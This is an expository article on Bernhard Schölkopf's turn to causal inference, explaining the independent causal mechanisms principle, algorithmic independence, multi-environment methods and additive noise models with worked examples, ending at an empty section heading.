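# Bernhard Schölkopf's turn to causal inference and the principle of independent causal mechanisms

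## How Schölkopf came to causality, and what the principle says

Causal inference is the study of how to work out from data what causes what, and what would happen if somebody changed part of a system. Ordinary statistics deals only with how variables are associated. For example, towns at high altitude tend to be cold, so a statistician can predict a town's temperature from its altitude, or the reverse. The correlation is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show that altitude is the cause.

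Bernhard Schölkopf, a German computer scientist born in 1968 and a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, has worked on causal inference since about 2005. He and his colleagues base much of their work on the independent causal mechanisms (ICM) principle, which holds that the process generating a system's variables consists of separate modules, one per variable, that do not inform or influence each other. They used the principle to try to determine which of two variables causes the other when only those two are measured, which earlier methods could not do.

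### From kernels to causes

Schölkopf studied physics and mathematics, wrote his doctoral thesis under the learning theorist Vladimir Vapnik, and became known for his work on kernel methods. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two data points are. It also places each point in a space with many dimensions, where linear methods can find relations that are curved in the original data.

In the Causal Bandits Podcast's *From Physics to Causal AI & Back*, Schölkopf traces his interest in causality to a conference where he heard Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who had built a mathematical theory of causation. He was "quite blown away" but carried on with kernels. Some years later Dominik Janzing, an old friend from his physics studies who was then working on quantum information, came to him with a student who wanted to work on causality. Neither man worked on the subject, but they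 decided it was close enough to machine learning to supervise the student together. The student persisted, and Schölkopf recalls getting "more and more sucked into it", until kernel methods were a small fraction of his work.

Janzing's background and Schölkopf's own influenced the work. Schölkopf describes the research on independent mechanisms as an attempt to capture how causal systems are physically realised, and he calls it "very much inspired by physics". Jonas Peters joined as a student and later co-wrote the group's textbook, *Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017). In its preface, the three credit Joris Mooij and Kun Zhang with a part in much of the research. Mooij worked on how causal models can arise from the differential equations of physics, and Zhang on transferring what a system has learned from one data source to another.

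Kernels also stayed useful, because much of causal inference requires testing whether variables are independent. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) explain in *From statistical to causal learning* that a kernel can turn a whole probability distribution into a single point in the high-dimensional space. To test whether two variables are independent, one measures the distance between the point for their joint distribution and the point for the distribution they would have if they were independent.

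At first the group worked on the field's standard problems, chiefly causal discovery, the recovery of causal structure from data. On the podcast Schölkopf says that he soon came to see many open problems of machine learning as causal ones. He makes the case in *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019). Learning algorithms mostly assume that new data will come from the same distribution as their training data. When that assumption fails, the algorithm may fail too. For example, a vision system may not recognise a cow because it is standing on a beach. A causal model breaks the distribution up into mechanisms, and a change of conditions may leave most of them unchanged. In its current *Research Overview*, his department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems puts this use of causality ahead of causal discovery as its main interest.

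### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. For altitude A and average temperature T the graph is A → T. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable:

A := N_A

T := f(A, N_T)

The sign ":=" marks an assignment, in which the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so it can't be rearranged like an ordinary equation. The noise terms N_A and N_T represent whatever affects each variable from outside the model, which for temperature might include local winds. The noise terms must be statistically independent of each other.

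The function f and the noise N_T together determine P(T | A), the distribution of temperatures at each altitude. This conditional distribution is the mechanism for temperature. Altitude has no cause in the model, so its mechanism is P(A), the distribution of altitudes.

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the rest in place. Pearl's notation for fixing the altitude at a value a is do(A := a). Peters and colleagues show with a small example how this differs from observation. Let the cause C follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the effect be E = 4C plus independent noise with the same distribution as C. Setting C to 2 moves the mean of E from 0 to 8, while setting E to 2 leaves the distribution of C unchanged. But observing that E equals 2 narrows the distribution of C to one with mean 8/17 and variance 1/17. Similarly, stained teeth may be evidence of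 smoking, but whitening them does not reduce smoking.

### Why two variables are the hard case

Experiments are often impossible, so researchers look for traces that the causal graph leaves in passive observations. The main trace comes from the Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of everything except its own direct and indirect effects once the values of its direct causes are known. Any structural causal model with independent noise terms satisfies this condition. Suppose altitude affects temperature and temperature affects heating bills, with no other links. Then altitude and heating bills are associated, but among towns with the same temperature, altitude doesn't help predict the bills.

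Different causal graphs can imply the same independences. In the standard example, given by Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) in *Causal Inference*, the chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C both imply only that A and C are independent given B. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent, and independence tests cannot distinguish them. In the graph A → B ← C, however, A and C are independent but usually become dependent once B is known. Independence tests on three variables can therefore sometimes reveal the direction of an arrow.

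With only two variables, such as altitude and temperature, there is no third variable to hold fixed, so the only available test is whether the two are independent of each other. Altitude and temperature are not. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued that such a dependence must arise because one variable causes the other or because a third variable causes both. Schölkopf illustrates these possibilities with the reported correlation between stork numbers and birth rates in European countries. The correlation is consistent with storks bringing babies, babies attracting storks, or economic development driving both.

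A better statistical test would not reveal which variable is the cause, because Peters and colleagues prove that any joint distribution of two real-valued variables fits a structural causal model in either direction. For example, one can rank each town's temperature among all towns at the same altitude, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The ranks spread evenly over that range at every altitude, so they are independent of altitude, and altitude and rank together determine the exact temperature. This gives a valid model for A → T, with the rank as noise. Ranking each town's altitude among towns of the same temperature gives an equally valid model for T → A. Both models reproduce the data perfectly and differ only in what they predict would happen if somebody heated or raised a town.

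In *Don’t chase after the Americans*, an interview for Leopoldina, the German national academy of sciences, Schölkopf was asked about detecting cause and effect in data. He replied that "It's impossible with data alone", but possible if one can intervene or if conditions change by themselves. His group's two-variable methods are consistent with that answer because they add an assumption about how causes and mechanisms relate, and their results depend on whether that assumption is a good one.

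### The principle and its three parts

Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, as Peters and colleagues state it, the causal process that generates a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". In terms of probability, the conditional distribution of each variable given its causes neither informs nor influences the other conditional distributions. With two variables, the modules are the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that produces the effect. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) repeats Peters and colleagues' wording as a basic assumption behind any discovery of causes from observation.

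The principle holds that mechanisms are independent, even though the variables themselves may be strongly dependent. For example, altitude and temperature are strongly correlated, so anyone who knows a town's temperature knows something about its altitude. The two independent mechanisms are the history of settlement that put towns at their various altitudes, which gives P(A), and the physics of the atmosphere, which gives P(T | A).

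**Changing one mechanism does not change the others.** If we raised the ground under a city, its temperature should fall, because the air would behave as it did before. If we instead built a massive heating system around the city, the temperature would rise but the altitude would stay the same. Milder changes of this kind sometimes occur naturally. Austrians and Swiss may have founded their cities in different sorts of places, so that the distribution of altitudes, P(A), differs between the two countries, while the same distribution of temperature given altitude, P(T | A), can hold in both.

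The reversed description lacks this stability, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in two countries temperature falls by 6 degrees per kilometre of altitude, with a random scatter of 2 degrees (one standard deviation). The altitudes of towns have a standard deviation of 500 metres in the first country and 250 metres in the second. A regression of temperature on altitude gives the same slope in both. A regression of altitude on temperature gives about 115 metres per degree in the first country and 60 in the second, even though the physics is identical, because the reversed slope also depends on where people built their towns.

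**Mechanisms carry no information about each other.** This part applies even to a single country in which nothing ever changes. Knowing exactly how temperature depends on altitude should not help one infer how many towns lie at each altitude. In the other direction, P(T) and P(A | T) are entangled, because P(A | T) equals P(T | A) multiplied by P(A) and divided by P(T), and so depends on both the physics and where the towns are. Peters and colleagues compare this to a beam of particles hitting an object. The particles carry information about the object's shape only after they scatter off it. Preparing a beam that would leave the collision in perfect order would require knowing the object's shape beforehand.

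"Information" is harder to define here, because an ordinary independence test needs many samples and there is only one distribution of altitudes and one law of temperature to compare. Janzing and Schölkopf define it using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object.

**Noise terms are independent.** The link to the principle is less obvious here. For any fixed value of the noise, the effect is an exact function of the cause, so noise can be thought of as a switch that selects the function. If the switches of two mechanisms were dependent, knowing which function one mechanism was using would give information about the other. Peters and colleagues call this view somewhat extreme. Where noise only shifts the output up or down, it selects among very similar functions, and they think a weak dependence might do little harm. They also observe that most work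 with causal graphs has used only this part of the principle. Independent noise makes the Markov condition hold, but it cannot by itself determine which of two variables is the cause, as the ranking of towns showed.

The book treats the three as aspects of one principle, but says that in a given case they may point to different causal structures. One can fail while the other two hold. Suppose a planner chooses sites for towns so that their average temperatures are evenly spaced. Moving a town still doesn't change how the atmosphere works, and the noise can still be independent of altitude, but the pattern of altitudes now contains a good deal of information about how temperature depends on altitude.

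### Older roots and present doubts

Much of this predates Schölkopf's interest in it, and Peters and colleagues trace its history. The biologist Sewall Wright drew path diagrams of inheritance in guinea pigs around 1920. In the 1930s and 1940s, econometricians including Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo asked what made an equation "structural". They answered that it should be autonomous, meaning that it should still hold when other parts of the economy change. Haavelmo read such equations as statements about hypothetical controlled experiments. The economist Kevin Hoover credits Herbert Simon with a criterion that is close to a method: X causes Y if an experiment can change the distribution of Y given X without altering the distribution of X. Pearl later described each link in a causal network as a stable and autonomous physical mechanism that one could change without changing the others.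 Schölkopf acknowledges that Pearl shaped his understanding of causality.

The Tübingen group chiefly added an emphasis on information and the idea of using it on a single set of observations from two variables. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, derive the principle from two standard assumptions, autonomy and independent noise, and read it as a claim that a mechanism stays the same when the distribution of its inputs changes. That reading covers the econometric tradition well, but not the example of the planner's towns, where both assumptions hold and the altitudes still contain information about the mechanism.

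Peters and colleagues say the principle is likely to fail in systems whose parts were designed or evolved to fit each other. Wang and colleagues, citing the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, note that even autonomy can fail. For example, a patient who receives a treatment may behave or report symptoms differently because of it, which changes the equation for the outcome.

*Causality in the human niche* (2025) raises a different objection, after splitting the principle into two versions. In the first, interventions are local. In the second, mechanisms are statistically independent, as if each had been drawn separately from a pool, so data about one reveal nothing about the rest. The paper argues that the second version is not always useful, whether or not it is metaphysically true, because similar objects have similar causal properties and people learn about one from another. The objection seems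 strongest where a learner meets many related systems. It has less force in the case of altitude and temperature, because the history of settlement and the physics of air have little in common.

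## Making the principle precise: algorithmic independence and changing environments

The group's first attempts to tell cause from effect relied on simplicity. In 2006 Janzing, Schölkopf and their colleague Xiaohai Sun proposed choosing the causal graph that breaks the joint distribution into the simplest conditional distributions. Suppose one variable is a switch with two positions and the other is a voltage whose distribution has two humps. If the switch sets the voltage, each position produces one hump, whereas nothing explains the two humps if the voltage moves the switch. The researchers fitted a family of simple conditional distributions in each direction and preferred the direction that fitted better. Janzing admits in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) that the 2006 arguments were "merely based on intuition".

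In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008; journal version 2010), Janzing and Schölkopf tried to justify the rule. They derived the preference for simple conditionals from the claim that mechanisms share no information, which required a measure of information that applies to single objects.

### Information shared by single objects

K(x) stands for the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x of zeros and ones, the length of its shortest program. A million zeros have a very low complexity, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is

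I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

where K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both. It is the number of bits that one saves by compressing the strings together. The equation holds only up to a constant, which depends on the programming language and not on the strings.

Janzing and Schölkopf extend Reichenbach's argument to single objects and treat a large value of I(x : y) as evidence of a causal link. If two essays have long passages in common, somebody probably copied. But a long overlap is weak evidence if a short program can generate it. For example, two people asked to write down 1,000 binary digits might both write the digits of π, which begin 110010010000111111. Because a short program produces these digits, the two strings have very little information to share. Background knowledge also matters. The genomes of two strangers share much because both people are human,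 so only what they share beyond that suggests that they are related.

The algorithmic Markov condition extends this reasoning to a whole causal graph. Given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, its non-effects should be of no further help in describing it. Equivalently, up to a constant,

K(x₁, …, xₙ) = K(x₁ | causes of x₁) + … + K(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

where each term is the length of the shortest program that produces an object from the shortest description of its direct causes. Janzing and Schölkopf prove the condition from a model in which a short program computes each object from its direct causes and one extra input. The extra inputs share no information, and they correspond to the noise terms of a structural causal model.

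This condition cannot identify which of two strings is the cause. Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, point out that describing x first and then y given x takes as many bits as describing y first and then x given y.

### The source and the machine

To find the causal direction, Janzing and Schölkopf apply the same idea to the distributions instead of the measurements. They imagine a source that emits values of X according to P(X), and a machine that turns each value into a value of Y according to P(Y | X). Neither device's design depends on which values pass between them. If the designs share information, the devices must be causally linked in some other way, such as through an engineer who built both.

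When the direction is unknown, they prefer a graph that needs no such extra link. Their postulate accepts a causal graph only if, up to a constant,

K(P(X₁, …, Xₙ)) = K(P(X₁ | causes of X₁)) + … + K(P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ))

Under the postulate, the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of the shortest descriptions of the mechanisms, one after another. For X → Y, the algorithmic mutual information I(P(X) : P(Y | X)) is therefore zero. Janzing and Schölkopf credit Jan Lemeire and Erik Dirkx with an earlier statement of the postulate.

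Their main example has the same form as the switch and the voltage. X is −1 or 1 with equal chance, and Y is Gaussian with mean μ + λX and standard deviation σ, where μ, λ and σ share no information. In the forward direction, P(X) is a fair coin, which takes only a constant number of bits to describe and contains no information about the parameters μ, λ and σ that specify P(Y | X). The direction X → Y therefore satisfies algorithmic independence.

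In the backward direction, P(Y) is a mixture of two Gaussians centred at μ − λ and μ + λ, and its description already needs all three parameters. The reversed conditional is

P(X = 1 | y) = ½(1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²))

This is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its centre is at μ, and its steepness depends on λ/σ². Anyone who has the description of P(Y) can work out both numbers, so P(Y) and P(X | Y) share K(μ) + K(λ/σ²) bits. The postulate therefore rules out Y → X.

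For instance, let μ be 10 volts, λ be 3 and σ be 1. The voltages cluster around 7 and 13, and the curve crosses one half at 10, midway between the clusters. If the voltage were the cause, the mechanism that moves the switch would match the voltage clusters for no apparent reason.

Janzing and Schölkopf then detune the curve by choosing its parameters without regard to P(Y). If we move its centre from 10 to 12 in the numerical example, about one in six voltages in the upper hump occurs with X = −1. The voltages at each switch position are no longer Gaussian, and describing the joint distribution requires the curve's new parameters as well as the original three. Y → X would be plausible for data like that.

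The postulate can reject Y → X without comparing its simplicity with that of X → Y. It can also reject both directions, in which case Janzing and Schölkopf suspect a hidden common cause, biased selection of the data or a causal loop.

A counting argument suggests that the example is typical. If there are N possible distributions of the cause and M possible mechanisms, there can be N × M different distributions of the effect and as many reversed conditionals. Choosing one of N × M possibilities takes as many bits as choosing both the cause's distribution and the mechanism. The reversed description requires two such choices, one for the effect's distribution and one for the reversed conditional, so it can be up to twice as long as the causal description.

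### Problems in applying the postulate

No algorithm can compute K in general, which makes the postulate harder to apply than an ordinary independence test. In statistics, no finite sample can prove that two variables are independent, but a strong enough correlation justifies concluding that they are dependent. With algorithmic information, neither conclusion is safe. A program that computes x from y may exist even if we haven't found it. Finding one doesn't establish dependence either, because x may also have a short program of its own that nobody has noticed, as could happen with the digits of π, and then the strings share almost nothing. Janzing and Schölkopf accept this limitation and defend K as an idealisation that can guide the search for practical rules. Additive noise models and IGCI are two computable substitutes.

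Another substitute is minimum description length (MDL), which considers a limited family of models instead of all programs. It adds the bits needed to describe a model to the bits needed to describe the data once the model is known. The postulate concerns only the true distributions, not data. But Marx and Vreeken prove that describing the data adds the same amount on average in both directions, so including it doesn't change the comparison. This requires describing the model for each conditional without using data on the variable it conditions on. Otherwise the wrong direction can save bits by using the dependence that should count against it.

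Exact probabilities can also have infinite complexity. For example, a coin's chance of heads may be a number that no program can output. Describing probabilities only to a certain accuracy solves this, but a distribution over two values then contains very little information, so the postulate is of little use when both variables are binary.

Janzing and Schölkopf admit to "some unease" about the complexity of a true distribution, and they offer a version that uses only observed strings. Suppose a source always emits the same long random string, and a machine deletes some digits from one end or the other. In two runs, the machine cuts opposite ends. If the shortened strings were the causes, then given the second shortened string, the second full string would not help describe the first shortened string. But it does help, because it contains the digits that the second shortened string lacks.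 Two observations are enough to reject the wrong direction, though only because each string contains so much information.

### Are mechanisms really independent?

Janzing and Schölkopf adopt independence as a first principle. They point out that in their theory it would be circular to argue that the source and the machine share no information because nothing connects them. That argument relies on the rule that shared information requires a causal link. The rule is a special case of the algorithmic Markov condition, which they derived from a model that already assumes independent mechanisms. The derivation by Wang and colleagues doesn't remove the need for a first principle, because it doesn't cover shared information.

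Designed and evolved systems are the obvious counterexamples to the principle, and the switch and voltage example can be modified to show why. Suppose an engineer builds a receiver that reads a noisy voltage and decides which of two signals it represents. The engineer knows the voltages cluster around 7 and 13 and therefore sets the threshold at 10. The voltage is now the cause and the receiver's decision is the effect, but the mechanism was chosen to fit the distribution of the cause, so the two are not independent.

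Janzing and Schölkopf reply that such a fit indicates a further causal link, in this case through the engineer. This is reasonable if we already know the causal direction, but otherwise the postulate can mislead us. A receiver whose decisions followed the S-shaped curve exactly would produce the same joint distribution as the original example, and we would infer from the postulate that the decision is the cause, because that hypothesis doesn't require an engineer. The method therefore depends on knowing that neither a person nor a process such as evolution has matched the mechanism to its input.

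Independence also fails when a mechanism repeats, as in a stationary time series, where the same mechanism produces each value from the previous one. The forward rule also determines the backward rule, and comparing their complexities doesn't reveal the direction of time. A non-stationary process is more informative. Suppose a particle starts at position z and moves one step right with probability q, or otherwise one step left. In forward time, the starting point depends only on z and the stepping rule only on q. In backward time, the distribution of the final position and the rule for stepping back both depend on z, so they share information.

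### Defining direction by what one can change

*A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2024) goes further and uses independent mechanisms to define causal direction. It addresses variables such as gross national product, for which it is unclear what would count as an intervention. An intervention on national product should affect employment only through national product, but we would already need to know the causal graph to check this.

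Phenomenological causality starts from a list of elementary actions, which are things someone can do to the system in one step. X causes Y if some of these actions change P(X) but not P(Y | X), and all the others change P(Y | X) but not P(X).

One example is a hutch of rabbits, where the variables are the total food eaten per day and the food eaten per rabbit. When food is plentiful, adding rabbits changes the total but not the amount per rabbit, while giving them an appetiser changes both, so the amount per rabbit is the cause. When food is scarce, adding rabbits changes only the amount per rabbit, while supplying more food changes both, so the total is the cause.

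Under this definition, a causal graph has independent mechanisms by construction, so no data could show that causal mechanisms are dependent. The causal direction may also change with the list of actions. That matters little for altitude and temperature, where we can raise the ground or heat the air separately, but it could matter a lot for economic totals.

In *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026) also observe that many measured variables have no well-defined interventions, but their response is more empirical. They assume that the strength of an observed association limits the strength of the causal effect, and use past randomised trials to learn how tight the limit is.

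### Using several environments

A less abstract way to look for independent mechanisms is to compare data collected under different conditions, as with the Austrian and Swiss towns. The reversed conditionals rarely change one at a time. Janzing and Garrido Mejia illustrate why with a child who releases a ball on a sloping track and light barriers that measure its speed further along. An older child tends to start the ball higher, which changes only P(start), and moving the barriers changes only P(speed | start). To change P(speed) but not P(start | speed), someone would have to change both the child's behaviour and the barriers so that one change compensates for the other.

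In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues generalise this as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that a small change in a distribution usually affects only a few of the causal conditionals but may affect most of the terms in a non-causal factorisation. They present the hypothesis as a consequence of the ICM principle, but it seems to go further. Mechanisms could be independent and still all change at once, as when a second hospital differs from the first in its patients, staff and equipment.

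Kun Zhang and colleagues, whom Janzing and Garrido Mejia cite, looked for causal structure by observing which conditional distributions change independently across datasets. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) provides a theory for such methods and turns the independence of mechanisms into a testable condition.

The starting point is exchangeability, which means that the probability of a sequence of observations doesn't depend on their order. Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable but not independent, since a run of heads is evidence that the coin favours heads. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones behaves as if someone had first drawn a bias at random and then tossed a coin with that bias repeatedly.

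The causal version concerns an infinite exchangeable sequence of pairs (X₁, Y₁), (X₂, Y₂) and so on. It adds one condition, which must hold for every n:

Y₁, …, Yₙ are independent of Xₙ₊₁, given X₁, …, Xₙ

Guo and colleagues prove that the data then behave as if someone had drawn two parameters, θ and ψ, independently, where θ determines P(X) and ψ determines P(Y | X). The informal claim that the mechanisms are independent thus becomes the precise claim that θ and ψ are statistically independent.

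In their example, X is a patient's symptom and Y is the doctor's diagnosis. If we know a patient's symptom, the next patient's symptom doesn't help us predict the first patient's diagnosis.

An invented example shows how the reversed condition fails. Suppose 80% of patients have the symptom in half of all hospitals, and 20% in the other half. Doctors everywhere diagnose the disease in 90% of patients with the symptom and 10% of those without it. A patient with the symptom has a 90% chance of the diagnosis, whether or not the next patient has the symptom. A patient with the diagnosis also has a 90% chance of having the symptom. But this rises to 94% if the next patient at the same hospital is diagnosed too, and falls to 83% if not, because whether the next patient is diagnosed gives evidence of how common the symptom is at that hospital.

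If the symptom were equally common in every hospital, both conditions would hold and the test could not determine the causal direction. Variation between environments thus provides information that a single set of independent samples lacks.

Given enough environments, Guo and colleagues can distinguish X → Y, Y → X and no connection. They also have to assume faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data results from the causal graph and not from effects that happen to cancel out. The method can't tell apart the graphs that contain hidden common causes. Guo and colleagues proved the theorem for variables with a finite number of values and conjectured that it also holds for continuous ones.

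The theorem's condition is testable because it concerns a population of environments, whereas the algorithmic postulate concerns one source and one machine. But this also exposes the method to the objection in *Causality in the human niche* that mechanisms are often not statistically independent. Suppose hospitals with many seriously ill patients hire better doctors. The next patient's symptom then gives information about the quality of the doctors, and so about the first patient's diagnosis. The condition therefore fails in the true causal direction, from symptom to diagnosis.

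*Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) argues that ordinary two-variable datasets are also better modeled as exchangeable. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) investigates how few environments are enough to identify the graph when the noise distributions change but the functions stay fixed.

Schölkopf's group has also begun to use the principle as a design goal. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) apply it to a language model using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activity and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. If two features point in similar directions, changing one also alters the effect of the other. They therefore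 trained the autoencoder with a penalty that pushed the features towards being at right angles to each other, inserted it halfway through a small model, Gemma 2 2B, and trained the model further with the autoencoder in place.

In one test, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" while the model solved an arithmetic problem. The solution was then about Aquaman, but the answer was still correct. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, the model had about the same accuracy with or without the penalty. The penalty was added to make the features independent, so the experiment doesn't test whether mechanisms in nature are independent.

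## Two methods for telling cause from effect: additive noise and IGCI

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so Schölkopf's group needed signs of a wrong causal direction that they could measure in data. The additive noise model (ANM) method uses signs in the noise of the effect. Information-geometric causal inference (IGCI) is for relations with almost no noise, and relies on the shape of the curve that links the two variables. *Identification of Bivariate Causal Directionality Based on Anticipated Asymmetric Geometries* (2026) still names them as the two leading methods. Both assume that one variable causes the other, with no hidden common cause, feedback loop or selection bias.

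### Additive noise models

Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, assume that the effect has the form

Y = f(X) + N, with N independent of X

The function f can be almost any curve, but the noise can only shift the effect up or down. If altitude causes temperature in this way, temperatures vary as widely among mountain towns as among towns at sea level, and only the average differs. Without this restriction on the noise, a structural causal model can fit any two variables with either one as the cause.

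The model builds on *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (2006), in which Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues studied linear functions. Most researchers had assumed Gaussian noise, which leaves only variances and covariances to work with, and these fit both causal directions equally well. Shimizu and colleagues assumed non-Gaussian noise instead, which let them recover the whole causal graph with independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals into their independent sources.

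A small example shows why Gaussian noise is a problem. Let Y = X + N, where X and N are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which leaves the residual X − Y/2 = (X − N)/2. This residual has variance ½ and is uncorrelated with Y, and because the two are jointly Gaussian, it is also independent of Y. The model X = Y/2 + noise therefore fits as well as the true one.

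Now let X and N each be −1 or 1 with equal chance. The variances and the covariance stay the same, and the best prediction of X is still Y/2. But if Y is 2 or −2, we know X exactly and the residual is 0. If Y is 0, the residual is −1 or 1. The residual therefore depends on Y, so the backward model fails.

Hoyer and colleagues showed that a curved function can also reveal the causal direction. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and Y = X² plus noise of either 0.1 or −0.1. When we predict Y from X, the residual is ±0.1 whatever X is. When we predict X from Y, the best prediction is always 0, because −1 and 1 are equally likely when Y is near 1, so the residual is X itself. This residual is uncorrelated with Y but still depends on it, because it is 0 when Y is near 0 and either −1 or 1 when Y is near 1. The method therefore needs a test that detects any kind of dependence, not just correlation.

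In that example, two values of X give the same X², but the method also works when f is invertible. Janzing (2015), in *A common principle behind thermodynamics and causal Inference*, explains why using the width of the noise. For example, f(x) = x + x³ has slope 1 at x = 0 and slope 13 at x = 2. If the points scatter equally far above and below the curve at both places, their sideways scatter is about 13 times narrower at x = 2 than at x = 0. A backward model would fit only if the sideways scatter were constant.

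### When the direction is identifiable

The main theorem of Hoyer and colleagues shows that ambiguous cases are rare, provided that the densities are positive everywhere and that both the densities and f are three times differentiable. For a fixed function and noise distribution, the log-densities of X that also allow a backward model lie in a space of at most three dimensions, while the space of all log-densities has infinitely many.

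The proof compares two ways of writing the same joint density. In the forward model,

log p(x, y) = ν(y − f(x)) + ξ(x)

where ν is the log-density of the noise and ξ that of X. If a backward model X = g(Y) + M also holds, then log p(x, y) is a function of x − g(y) plus a function of y. Differentiate this form twice by x, then separately once by x and once by y, and divide the first result by the second. This gives −1/g′(y), which doesn't depend on x. The forward form must give the same ratio, and this requirement amounts to a third-order differential equation for ξ. Once we choose the value, slope and curvature of ξ at one point, the equation determines the rest, so there are only three numbers to choose.

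The theorem also needs a technical condition on f and the noise, which is met if, for example, f has no flat stretches and the log-density of the noise is not linear (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013, *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*).

If X and the noise are both Gaussian, only a linear f allows a backward model. Hoyer and colleagues give a non-Gaussian exception, Y = −X + N, where X and N both follow the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values. No linear backward model fits, but the nonlinear model X = log(1 + e^(−Y)) + noise fits perfectly.

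Ambiguous cases may be more common in practice than the theorem suggests. Many real relations are close to linear with roughly Gaussian noise, and for these a finite sample may not be enough to identify the causal direction, even if the exact distribution would be.

The assumption of additive noise can also fail when a step between cause and effect is unmeasured. Wang and colleagues point out that if X → Y and Y → Z both have additive noise, the relation between X and Z may not. For example, let Y be X plus or minus 0.1, and let Z = Y². At X = 1, Z is 0.81 or 1.21, a gap of 0.4. At X = 10, Z is 98.01 or 102.01, a gap of 4. The gap grows with X, so the noise between X and Z is not additive.

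### The procedure and the first experiments

Hoyer and colleagues first test whether X and Y are independent. If the variables are independent, they infer no causal relation. Otherwise they fit a curve that predicts Y from X and test whether the residuals are independent of X. They then do the same with the variables swapped. If only one direction passes, they tentatively accept it. If both pass, they can't determine the direction from the data, and if neither passes, the true mechanism must be more complex than the model allows.

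They tested for independence with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a kernel-based measure of dependence. The test yields a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much dependence if the residuals were independent of the supposed cause. A low p-value therefore counts against the causal direction being tested.

An overly flexible curve can make a wrong model pass. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that a poorly fitted curve can leave residuals that depend on the input even in the true direction, and that a backward curve may predict well and still leave such residuals. Accurate prediction therefore does not indicate the causal direction.

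The researchers first simulated data from Y = X + bX³ + N, with 300 samples per trial and 100 trials per setting. They rejected a direction if its p-value was below 2%. In one set of trials they kept the relation linear (b = 0) and varied how far X and N departed from Gaussian, and in another they kept X and N Gaussian and varied b. In both, the method found the true direction once the departure from the linear Gaussian case was large enough. It also worked for positive b, where the function is invertible.

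They then tried real data:

| Data | Forward model | Forward p-value | Backward p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Faithful geyser | length of eruption → wait until the next | 0.5 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Abalone (shellfish) | age → shell length | 0.19 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 349 German weather stations | altitude → temperature | 0.017 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Old Faithful, shifted by one step | wait → length of the next eruption | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

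The geyser and abalone data give clear results in the expected direction. The abalone result is somewhat surprising because shell length varies more at some ages than at others, which violates the assumption of additive noise.

The result for altitude and temperature is less clear. The larger p-value, 0.017, is below the 2% level that the researchers used in their simulations, so applying the procedure strictly would reject both directions. The conclusion that altitude is the cause depends on preferring the direction with the much larger p-value.

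Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, explain that errors in the fitted curve can make the residuals depend on X even if the true noise doesn't, so the usual threshold may be too strict. They therefore compare the two directions, assuming that an additive noise model holds in exactly one, and choose the direction whose residuals depend less on the input. They also prove that a version of this procedure finds the right direction as the sample grows, if the assumption is true.

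However, a comparison always picks a direction, even if neither model fits. For example, Hoyer and colleagues rejected both directions for the shifted geyser data, but the backward p-value was larger. Someone who only compared the p-values would conclude that an eruption determines how long the geyser waited before it.

### Allowing for distorted measurements

Additive noise is a strong assumption about units. If Y is X multiplied by a random positive factor, the noise isn't additive, but it becomes additive when we take logarithms of both variables. In the post-nonlinear model of Zhang and Hyvärinen (2009), in *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, the effect is

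Y = h(f(X) + N)

where h is an invertible function that can represent, for instance, distortion by a sensor. An additive noise model is the special case in which h changes nothing.

To test whether X causes Y, Zhang and Hyvärinen train neural networks to find one function of Y and one of X whose difference is as independent of X as possible. That difference is their estimate of the noise, and they test its independence as before.

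They prove, under smoothness conditions and for noise that can take any value, that the causal direction is ambiguous in only five cases. One is the linear Gaussian case, and in the other four the noise comes from one of two special families built from exponentials. If f is not invertible, the direction is always identifiable. An early version of the method got all eight pairs right in a 2008 competition, though Peters, Mooij and colleagues note that post-nonlinear models are harder to fit than additive ones.

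### Why additive noise should indicate the cause

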